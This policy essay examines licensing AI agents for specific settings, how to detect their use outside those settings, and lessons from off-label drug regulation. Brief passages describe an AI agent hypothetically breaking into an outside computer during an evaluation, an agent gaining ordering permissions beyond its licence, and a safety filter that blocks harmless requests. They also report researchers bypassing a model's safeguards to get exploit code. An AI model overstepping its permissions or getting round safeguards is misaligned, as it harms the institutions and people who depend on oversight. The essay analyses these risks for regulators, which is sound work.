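In the middle row, 20,000 sessions are off-label and the classifier catches 18,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 19,600 of the other 980,000, or 2%, so slightly less than half of its flags are right. In the last row, the classifier is just as accurate, but only 1,000 sessions are off-label, so false alarms far outnumber the 900 it catches. Its specificity would have to rise to about 99.9% for half the flags to be right at that rate.

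The true rate of off-label use will depend heavily on the product. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) estimates that roughly 4% to 8% of conversations in two large collections of chatbot logs are about health and medicine. If a general assistant had no licence for medical use, off-label sessions might be common enough for the flags to be fairly reliable, though many of these sessions would involve only harmless questions. A specialised agent that only hospital staff can open would probably have a much lower rate.

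The assumed accuracy is also generous. *Fence* (2026) tested four classifiers that detect off-topic requests on 200 real queries, 46 of them off-topic, and found that they were right 72% to 77% of the time. A classifier that passed every query would also have been right 77% of the time. The model trained for the purpose was better than the others at catching off-topic requests, judging by a measure that weights both kinds of query equally, but it fell far short of the assumed 90% and 98%.

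A second check would remove many false alarms. If another classifier with the same accuracy reviewed the 20,880 flags in the last row, it would keep about 810 correct flags and 400 false ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss about 90 off-label sessions that the first classifier had caught. These figures assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models with similar training.

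It may be better to judge institutions than single sessions. A hospital with 1,000 sessions, all within the licence, would get about 20 flags. If a tenth were off-label, it would get about 108. No single flag would prove much, but that total would be a good reason to visit the hospital. However, false alarms may be more common for some groups or topics than others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) raises this risk for its proposed filter, which rejects or redirects requests outside an agent's field. A classifier trained mostly on general medicine might flag a kidney ward's ordinary requests, so the regulator should compare that ward with other kidney wards and with its own past.

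### The privacy cost of reading logs

Each false alarm may lead a stranger to read a session that broke no rule. In the 0.1% example, reviewers who read every flagged session would open about 22 licensed sessions for each off-label one. Those sessions contain patients' diagnoses and medicines in a hospital, or customers' payments in a bank.

Privacy protections also make the classifier harder to check. Anthropic says it could not manually inspect the data behind its 2026 figures, so it relied on its model's classifications and on tests with internal data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find even their privacy-preserving system invasive.

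Much of the review could happen inside the hospital, which already holds the records. Its software could first check facts that reveal little about a patient, such as the time, the ward, the staff member's role and the tools the agent used. A reviewer would open the text only if these facts looked wrong or the classifier had flagged the text. The developer and the regulator would receive counts for each licence, and an inspector could examine a small sample on site. This protects patients' privacy fairly well, but it relies on the hospital to count honestly, so someone outside has to be able to check the counts.

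### Identifiers for licensed agents

Anthropic's data included a group of requests to retrieve and display patients' medical records. A developer that sees its model open such a record cannot tell from that action alone whether the customer is a licensed hospital, an unlicensed clinic or a programmer running a test. An identifier attached to each request could show which. In work from 2024 that Anthropic cites, Chan and colleagues assessed how agent identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible.

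For the medication agent, a scheme might work like this:

1. The regulator issues a number for each licensed site and lists the task, the agent's version and the conditions in a register.
2. The hospital's software attaches that number and a session number to every request, with a digital signature that only the hospital can produce.
3. The developer's servers check that the licence is valid and covers the version in use.
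4. The hospital's records system makes the same check before it opens a record for the agent.

Each licensed site could be required to send its licence number with every request to the agent. This resembles the Spravato programme, in which pharmacies may supply the drug only to certified sites. The developer could use the numbers to group requests into sessions, count flags for each licence, and notice requests for medical records that carried no licence number. If the regulator suspended a licence, the agent would stop working at that site and continue elsewhere.

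An identifier shows who is using the agent and under which licence, but not what for. A discharge plan from a licensed hospital would carry a valid number even if the hospital's licence did not cover discharge planning. The scheme would also give developers and regulators a detailed record of which institutions use which agents, which companies might regard as commercially sensitive. The number should identify the institution rather than the patient or the member of staff. The hospital can keep the staff member's name in its own log.

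### Audits of licensed institutions

Auditors can find departures from the licence that do not show in the text of a request. Without relying on a language model's judgement, an auditor could compare the times of the medication agent's sessions with the pharmacists' rota, and the patients it handled with the hospital's records of pregnancy and chemotherapy.

Questionnaires like those in the Spravato audits are a poor way to catch a careless or dishonest institution. An audit of agents should instead use records that the institution keeps for other reasons, such as rotas, pharmacy stock and bills, much as insurance claims exposed the unsuitable fentanyl prescribing.

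Auditors should also read some sessions at random, because a review of flagged sessions alone would miss whatever the classifier misses. If 2% of a hospital's sessions are off-label, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.2% chance of containing none, but if the share is 0.1%, that chance rises to about 74%. If auditors find no off-label use in 300 sessions, the rule of three lets them conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 1%. That may be enough for a low-risk task, but for a dangerous one they could also read every session in which the agent used a sensitive tool.

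An audit covers only systems the institution controls. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports evidence that health workers are increasingly using general language models for clinical decisions, although the models are not intended for that use. If a doctor uses her own phone to ask a chatbot for a dose, the hospital has no log to audit.

### Reports from outsiders

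Some off-label use will go undetected unless someone outside the institution notices it. Delegates at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop pointed out that lay users may not know which uses a product's maker has validated, so they may not recognise when the product goes beyond them. They suggested that outside clinicians and the organised health system could act as "smoke detectors". They also wanted manufacturers to monitor customer reviews for signs of unintended use. A review praising a note-taking tool for its diagnoses would be one such sign.

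The products themselves now give users fewer warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) looked for medical disclaimers in models' answers to clinical questions and their interpretations of medical images. eMarketer reports that 26% of outputs contained one in 2022, but about 1% did in 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not count on its own, so the figures may understate the models' caution. Still, a patient who never sees a warning has less reason to think she is using the product for something it was not built to do.

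Outsiders can warn about misuse in general without knowing of a specific breach. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. A regulator needs more detail than that before it can act against a licence holder.

The workshop's delegates suggested a channel for reporting products used outside their intended purpose, perhaps modelled on the way security researchers report software flaws. The channel would work better if the agent's output carried a short label with the licensed task and the licence number. A family doctor who received a discharge plan marked "admission medication lists only" would then see at once that the agent had been used outside its licence, and would know whom to tell.

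Employees often know more than outsiders, as the whistleblower in the Insys case did. A nurse may know that her ward uses the agent at night without a pharmacist. Licensing rules should let her report this directly to the regulator and protect her job if she does. But reports from employees and outsiders will be patchy, for the same reasons that most drug reactions go unreported, and staff are especially unlikely to report a use that everyone on the ward finds helpful.

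### Open-weight models on local computers

Most of these methods rely on a developer, a host or an institution that keeps logs. When someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on a local computer, the developer receives no requests to classify. Ong and colleagues add that third parties can freely modify and retrain open models, and that these models were fast approaching closed ones on medical tasks.

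Many developers of open models restrict use through clauses in the copyright licence, which is a private contract and not a regulator's permission. The licence for BLOOM, a language model, forbids using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, studied these clauses on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In January 2024, 41,700 repositories there used a Responsible AI License, the most common type of licence with such clauses. That was 24% of the repositories with a stated licence, up from 1% in September 2022.

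Such a clause gives the developer grounds to act against someone who breaks it, and a company with lawyers will probably take it seriously. But it gives the developer no way to detect a breach. Almost all the licences that McDuff and colleagues examined prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but the restrictions mostly only name a forbidden use. They do not set up anything like a certified clinic's monitoring forms.

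If a hospital runs an open model on its own servers, the regulator can still require it to keep logs, control the agent's permissions and admit auditors, whoever made the model. The hospital's records system can also refuse any agent without a valid licence number. Running the model locally may protect patients' privacy, because their records stay on the hospital's servers. Oversight is weakest for individuals and for small firms that have never applied for a licence. A regulator could learn of them through complaints, advertisements or harm to a customer, but it would have no routine way to see what they do.

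### What should follow a detection

A person should look at the evidence before anyone punishes an institution. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic did not act on Clio's results alone, and that authorised staff reviewed suspicious groups before removing accounts. Anthropic also generally did not remove an account for a single breach of its rule against explicit content. A regulator should be at least as careful, because many flags are false.

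The investigator should find out whether the agent acted on the request or only received it. If a doctor asked the medication agent for a discharge plan and it declined, the safeguard worked and there was no off-label use. If it complied, the investigator should check whether its instructions included the limit. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that often nobody will have given the software the rule, which the hospital can correct the same day. The hospital should then search its logs for earlier cases and have a clinician check the patients involved.

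A warning is enough for an isolated breach of the licence that put nobody in much danger, provided the hospital fixes the cause. The regulator should still record the breach, because the same mistake on three wards may mean that the licence is confusing or the product is misleading. If many hospitals start using an agent for the same unlisted task within a few weeks, the regulator should find out what the developer's sales staff have told them.

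Suspension suits serious danger, repeated breaches or concealment. If only one ward runs the agent without a pharmacist, the hospital can switch it off there and keep using it elsewhere. If the agent has gained permission to place orders, the hospital should suspend it everywhere until it has removed that permission and found out how it arose. The hospital needs staff ready to do the work by hand, or the suspension could harm patients. The regulator also has to be willing to suspend agents, unlike the manufacturers in the fentanyl programme, who removed nobody for inappropriate prescribing.

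Some off-label uses will prove valuable, as some off-label prescriptions do. If doctors keep asking the medication agent to plan discharges, they may have found a need, and the logs show how often it arises and what they ask for. The hospital or the developer should then be able to apply for a licence that covers the task, with close supervision at first. The existing sessions could help them design a trial but could not replace one, because doctors probably chose the easier cases and nobody checked the results systematically.

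The regulator could encourage such applications by treating hospitals leniently when they report their own off-label use early. Otherwise, a hospital that searched its logs would mainly be collecting evidence against itself. Leniency should not cover continued use while the application is pending, so the agent should stop planning discharges until the regulator has approved at least a supervised trial, except in an emergency that the licence already provides for.

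## Should agents be licensed only for stated settings?

The argument for confining AI agents to stated settings has five premises:

1. Evidence that an agent is safe holds only for settings like those in which somebody tested it.
2. Some of the harms an agent could do elsewhere are too grave to leave to lawsuits, fines and recalls.
3. A regulator can define a setting clearly enough for a licence holder to know when it has left it.
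4. Somebody can detect departures at a tolerable cost.
5. The harm that licensing prevents is greater than the harm from delay and from good uses that never happen.

An agent needs separate approval for each setting only if safety evidence doesn't carry over to every setting, and it needs approval in advance only if courts can't remedy every harm afterward. These premises have to be checked for each agent, because one that holds for a hospital's agent may fail for a travel assistant.

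Evidence that an agent is safe in one setting often doesn't hold in another. The accuracy of the diagnostic agent OrthoPilot, for example, varied widely between hospitals. A licence can define staffing, permissions and patient groups quite clearly, but it is harder to separate tasks that differ only in wording, such as flagging a drug and recommending a dose. Detecting use outside the licence is practical where an institution controls its own records, and nearly impossible when someone runs a downloaded model at home. The harder questions are how serious the harms are and how much licensing costs.

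### When lawsuits come too late

Liability already deals with many harmful products without requiring anyone to get permission first. The economist Tabarrok notes in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000) that doctors face penalties for negligent prescribing and that drug makers can be sued too. One of his examples is fen-phen, a combination of diet drugs that doctors prescribed widely until 1997, when small studies linked it to heart-valve disease. Its producer settled a class action for $3.75 billion in 1999.

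The threat of damages has less effect on a company that could not pay them. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets sells banks a coding agent, and skipping a test leaves a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected harm is $5 million, but the company can lose only its $5 million in assets, so its own expected loss is $50,000. If the test costs $200,000, the company saves money by skipping it, even though the test would prevent expected harm of 25 times that amount.

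Compulsory insurance would correct much of this. An insurer that might have to pay $500 million would probably insist on the test and charge more for riskier uses. But it would need data to set the price, and there is little on a new kind of agent. Victims would still have to find out that an agent harmed them, which is hard when nobody can tell who wrote a medication list.

Some harms also happen too fast to stop or cannot be undone. Knight Capital's faulty trading software did its damage in less than an hour. A bank may recover its money, but a patient who dies because an agent left out her blood thinner can't be compensated.

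Carpenter and Ezell add that past harms are a poor guide to the worst ones. Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell worry about relying on experience because the most severe AI harms may create conditions that are hard to escape. They also warn that being able to imagine a catastrophe does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule.

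The second premise is therefore true of uses in which a mistake can kill someone, spread before anyone can stop it, or cost more than the responsible company could pay. It is false of most office work, such as booking meeting rooms.

### What waiting costs

Licensing can also lead to deaths if it delays something useful. Tabarrok's main example is beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. A researcher he cites estimated that another beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, so the example also gives a reason for caution.

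Tabarrok also cites a 1985 estimate that compares the United States with countries that had looser rules. By that estimate, the FDA's extra caution prevented 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, while its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. The estimate's author advised treating it with care because the data were uncertain. The numbers are also four decades old, and Tabarrok acknowledges that reviews became faster in the 1990s.

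His account of officials' incentives has held up better. When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but when it delays a drug that would have saved people, their families never find out that the drug would have helped. Officials therefore have reason to be too cautious, and officials at an agency for AI agents would have the same reason.

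How long a regulator should wait depends partly on how soon it would notice a failure. Suppose a developer wants to offer the hospital medication agent to nursing homes that have no pharmacist, and a trial there would take a year. If the agent works well, it would prevent 300 serious errors in that year. If it works badly, it would cause 900. Waiting for the trial is better only if the chance that it works badly is above 25%, the point at which the two expected totals are equal:

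0.25 × 900 = 0.75 × 300 = 225

Now suppose that monitoring would expose a bad agent within a month. The agent would cause 75 errors before the homes switched it off, and waiting would be better only if the chance of failure were above 80%. This calculation gives equal weight to errors the agent causes and errors it fails to prevent, which many people would dispute. It also leaves out rare disasters. But it shows why good monitoring weakens the case for a long trial, and why a supervised first stage is often better than a ban or unrestricted use.

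### What off-label prescribing shows

Tabarrok points to an inconsistency in US law, which requires a company to prove that a new drug works for its first use but requires no such proof for uses doctors add later. Off-label prescribing therefore resembles the system before 1962, when companies did not have to prove efficacy. If off-label prescribing serves patients well, Tabarrok argues, the efficacy requirement is doing more harm than good, and Congress should abolish it.

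Tabarrok gives good examples of the looser system working. In 1982 two researchers found a bacterium in the stomachs of people with ulcers and proposed that it caused the ulcers. Doctors later cured ulcers with the antibiotics amoxicillin and tetracycline, though neither was approved for that use when Tabarrok wrote. New uses of old drugs appeared in a standard reference work an average of two and a half years before the FDA recognised them.

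Most doctors do not draw his conclusion. In an online survey of about 500 physicians, almost all opposed requiring proof of efficacy for off-label uses, but most also wanted to keep the requirement for a drug's first use. Klein and Tabarrok (2008), in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, ask whether the doctors simply prefer whatever rules already exist.

Doctors can consistently support efficacy trials and still prescribe drugs off-label. Off-label prescribing depends on those trials, so it doesn't show how medicine would work without them. By the time a doctor tries a drug on a new illness, trials for the first use have usually shown what dose people tolerate and which side effects are common. Trying a drug that had passed only a small toxicity test would be much riskier.

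Later evidence also counts against Tabarrok's claim that off-label uses typically have extensive scientific support. In the Quebec study, most off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, and only those had clearly more adverse events than approved uses. The study measured harm and not benefit, so it cannot settle whether off-label prescribing is worthwhile overall, but it suggests that the value lies mainly in the uses that somebody has studied.

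Tabarrok argues persuasively that two famous disasters are weak evidence against off-label prescribing. The harmful part of fen-phen appears to have been fenfluramine and a close relative, both of which the FDA had approved. The other disaster involved encainide and flecainide, which the FDA approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a large trial found that they caused cardiac arrests instead of preventing them, even in approved uses. But only a trial that measured the right outcome revealed this, so the case supports improving efficacy trials, not abolishing them. A regulator could repeat the FDA's mistake by accepting an agent's agreement with doctors as proof that patients do well.

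Tabarrok's best lesson for agents is how to add uses to a licence. He describes a New Mexico law that required health plans to pay for an off-label use if a standard reference work recognised it as safe and effective. A regulator of agents could similarly let a professional body, such as a college of pharmacists, review published evidence and add a use without requiring each developer to run a new trial. That would keep much of the benefit of doctors' experiments while excluding uses that nobody has studied.

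### Too many uses and too little time

Critics of an "FDA for AI" say that drugs are the wrong comparison because AI models have no single intended use. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to a White House proposal for approving models, points out that nobody designs and tests a model for one illness, and that its valuable uses are endless, so a regulator could never list them all.

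A regulator would not have to list every permitted use if the law required licences only for specified high-stakes tasks and left everything else free. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses works roughly like this. A lawyer could use a general agent to summarise emails without a licence, while a hospital would need one before the same agent could handle prescriptions. But legislators will leave dangerous tasks off the list, as the EU's list apparently leaves out a bank's payment rules, so they would need a quick way to add them.

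Generality is also partly the seller's choice. The AI Now Institute observes that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. A company that wanted to sell an agent for prescribing would have to make such a claim to get a licence, but it could still sell a general product for other work.

The essay's other main objection is that approval would be too slow. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, while AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months. If a model stays current for a year, its users would lose a quarter of that time to a three-month approval process, and a 15-month process would end after the model was already out of date.

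The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the drug figure includes years of laboratory work and trials that follow patients through slow diseases. A trial of an agent can be much shorter, as the one in Kenyan clinics was. A change plan agreed in advance would let a developer update the agent without starting the approval process again. A hospital waiting for the newest version can usually keep using the approved one, so it misses only the improvement.

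Delay remains a serious objection to review when the improvement is large. If a new model halves the number of dangerous omissions, each month of review leads to deaths that the model would have prevented. The regulator should publish a deadline for each type of application and let the new version run under full supervision during the review.

### Unlicensed chatbots and small firms

Strict limits on a licensed tool can drive people to unrestricted ones. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop said the answer was for unregulated language models to stop giving medical advice altogether. That would protect the market for licensed tools, but it would also take free help away from people who can't get a doctor's appointment, and it would be almost impossible to enforce on models that anyone can download.

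A better answer is to have agents offer an alternative when they refuse a request. After June 2026, Anthropic added a filter to its Claude Fable 5 model that blocks certain cybersecurity requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes it to an older model. A licensed health agent could similarly refer the user to a nurse or to general information that a clinician has checked.

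The use of unlicensed products in place of licensed ones is a bigger problem for consumer products than for agents inside institutions. A doctor can ask an ordinary chatbot about a dose, but a chatbot can't write in a hospital's records or release a bank's payments without access, which the institution can refuse to any agent without a licence.

Approval also tends to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays. Tabarrok cites research finding that FDA rules caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller drug firms that specialised in variants of existing drugs. Small agent developers would face a similar disadvantage. If a trial costs $2 million, a developer with 500 hospital customers pays $4,000 per hospital, while a start-up with ten pays $200,000 per hospital.

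A licence for one use is much cheaper than approval of a whole model. A small company could build on a large developer's model, rely on a confidential file the developer had submitted to the regulator, and test only its own product. Public test sets and lower fees for small firms would also help. These measures would probably reduce large firms' advantage but not remove it. An agency might not mind much if small competitors disappeared, since it would have fewer firms to oversee.

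### Dangers that no setting contains

Some dangers do not depend on how a customer uses an agent. Carpenter and Ezell compare an abandoned drug with an abandoned model. There is little risk that somebody will seize the drug and put it to another use, but thieves could copy the model's weights and run it anywhere, even if the developer had decided never to release it.

An agent could also act beyond its test environment before any hospital or bank had applied for a licence, for instance by breaking into an outside computer during an evaluation. A regulator that reviewed only deployments would act too late to prevent this, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for some development work, such as very large training runs.

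This is a strong reason not to rely on context-specific licences alone, but it doesn't justify rejecting them, because securing a model's weights does not help a patient whose medication list is wrong.

These dangers also cross national borders more easily. A developer could train a model in a country with weaker rules, and a stolen copy could be used against people anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement would be far more important for advanced models than for medicines. A licence for agents in hospitals depends much less on such agreement, since a national regulator already has power over the hospitals.

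### Alternatives to licensing each setting

The US rule on off-label drugs, if applied to agents, would restrict developers but let trained professionals use agents outside the licensed settings. This is attractive when a professional decides case by case, knows the patient and is accountable for mistakes. It is much less attractive when a hospital's managers extend an agent to every ward at once, because nobody has judged whether it suits each patient.

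Some countries have given doctors less freedom. Tabarrok reported in 2000 that Israel made it illegal to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, and that the health services of Greece and New Zealand would not pay for a use that was not on a national list. He did not know whether Israel enforced its law. The Greek and New Zealand rules are the more useful precedent for agents, because a public insurer could refuse to pay for unlicensed uses without policing each one.

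A compromise would let a named professional use an agent outside its licence for one patient, if she records the reason and checks the result herself. A pharmacist might use the medication agent for a chemotherapy patient on a night when the specialist is away. If the ward began to do this every week, the hospital would have to apply to extend the licence, so that discretion is kept for cases a professional has actually judged.

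Voluntary certification is looser still. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, on a website critical of the FDA, objects only to making premarket testing compulsory. Tabarrok compares certification to the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical appliances, which manufacturers seek because it helps them sell. Hospitals and banks are expert buyers and might well insist on such a mark. But the patients and account holders who would bear the harm don't choose the agent, so their interests would count only as far as the buyer cared about them or feared being sued.

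Approving whole models, as Amodei proposes, makes every use depend on one decision, so a delay over concerns about cyberattacks also holds up translation and medical research. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) accepts that these concerns are legitimate but calls approval before release the wrong response.

The politics of model approval have been unstable. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. Later that month the White House called off the signing of a purely voluntary order about three hours before the ceremony, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). Tech Policy Press argues that the leaked draft differed from drug regulation mainly in its choice of regulator, because it gave the National Security Agency power to evaluate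 models in secret.

These policies can be combined, as they are in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval coexists with liability and professional standards in many industries. Liability is probably enough for most office agents. Where a mistake could be fatal, regulators can require evidence before licensing an agent, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the licence holder a reason to do more than the licence requires.

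### Who should write the restriction

A developer that sets the limits itself can face pressure from a customer to drop them, as Anthropic did from the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts barred two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that he gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

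Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, and courts have since disagreed about whether he acted lawfully. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law as retaliation for Anthropic's views and, in a ruling quoted by Techdirt, found that the company had been denied due process before the designation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

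Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's concern that restrictions could make a model shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. This is a sensible concern about any restricted agent, whatever one thinks of the ruling. A hospital agent that stopped halfway through a medication list could also do harm. A licence should specify what the agent does when it reaches a limit, such as finishing the current record and alerting a person, and the applicant should also test this behaviour.

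Anthropic argued that a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can decline to buy, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Most software contracts work this way. CCIA, a technology industry association, also objected to the D.C. Circuit's ruling, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

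The company gave a different reason for each ban. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An independent reviewer could test that claim, and better models might one day make it false. The company opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. No test could settle that objection, because a more accurate surveillance system might threaten people's rights even more.

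Who sets a limit should depend on the reason for it. Legislators should decide which uses are forbidden on principle and which need a licence. A regulator should decide whether the evidence is good enough for a licence and what safeguards to require. The developer knows the model best and should be free to set stricter limits, just as a drug company need not seek approval for every possible use. But a developer's contract is a poor substitute for law, since the developer can change the terms and a customer can switch to a less cautious supplier.

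The customer should not write the restriction alone either. A term like "any lawful use" leaves the limits to existing law, which may have no rule about how reliable an AI system must be. When the customer is the government, it may also control the regulator. A licensing agency would need enough independence to refuse an application from another part of the government, and the Pentagon case gives little reason to expect this to be easy.

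### Intervention without a licence

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could block a model without a licensing law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

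By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said several weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government never published its evidence.

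The order itself was also secret. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it probably rested on a 2018 export law that lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used that power for semiconductors going to China, but never so broadly.

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls that approach "a licensing system in disguise" and judges it worse than a formal licence, though its publisher, the Cato Institute, is a libertarian think tank that also opposes FDA-style approval for AI. Under a formal system, Congress would define the agency's powers, the agency would have to publish its reasons, and a company could appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, without a public standard for what would make its model safe enough.

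Londoño is right about the process, but is less convincing in concluding from the episode that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that it had let officials test the model and had received assurances about it. If so, cooperating did not protect the company.

The secret order may have caused less delay than a formal licence would have. It kept Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks, whereas a routine review could hold up every new model for months. But businesses can plan around a review with a known deadline more easily than around an order that takes effect immediately and cuts off all their uses of a model because of a concern about one of them.

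A rule for specific uses might have done less damage. The eventual remedy was a filter on certain security work, and people kept using Fable 5 for everything else. That is much closer to narrowing a drug's label than to withdrawing the drug. The filter still had to cover every user, because an attacker would be unlikely to apply for a licence.

Officials can misuse formal licensing too. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, describes how China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after deployment. Officials later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety, which gave them a veto over AI products' output. The institute warns that an American agency with power over releases could extract concessions in the same way.

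A licence for a stated setting would give officials less leverage over a company than a general licence, because refusing it would stop one use rather than the whole business. The law could narrow officials' discretion further by limiting the grounds for refusal to evidence of harm in that setting, and by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. Regulators would still need an emergency power to suspend an agent, but a suspension should expire within weeks unless the regulator publishes its case.

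### Which agents fit the argument best

The case for a licence is strongest where a mistake would be serious, the institution controls what the agent can reach, and people have a tolerable alternative while they wait for approval. The table compares five agents on these points.

| Agent | Harm from use outside its setting | Can anyone check the setting? | Cost of confining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent that drafts medication lists | Possibly fatal | Mostly, from permissions, rotas and patient records | Moderate, since pharmacists can do the work meanwhile |
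| Coding agent that changes a bank's payment rules | Very large losses within minutes | Yes, through its credentials | Low, since engineers can make the changes |
| App that renews prescriptions | Fatal for some drugs, trivial for others | The drug list, yes; the patient's condition, only partly | High where doctors are scarce |
| Personal assistant for email and travel | Usually small and reversible | Hardly, because its tasks vary so much | High, because people would lose many small uses |
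| Open-weight agent on a home computer | Depends on the user | Almost never | Falls mainly on people who obey the rule |

The bank's coding agent is the clearest case because its credentials define the limits of its task, and engineers can still use the same software freely on other projects. The medication agent is nearly as clear, although its task is harder to define precisely.

The prescription app should have different terms for different drugs, as Utah's AI office proposed. A patient without a doctor may be safer with an automatic renewal of her blood pressure tablets than with no renewal, but that argument is much weaker for a blood thinner.

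Liability and ordinary consumer law suit the personal assistant better than a licence does. But this depends on what the assistant can do, not on what its maker calls it. If a clinic connected it to the prescribing system, it would need a licence for that work, even if it still mostly booked appointments.
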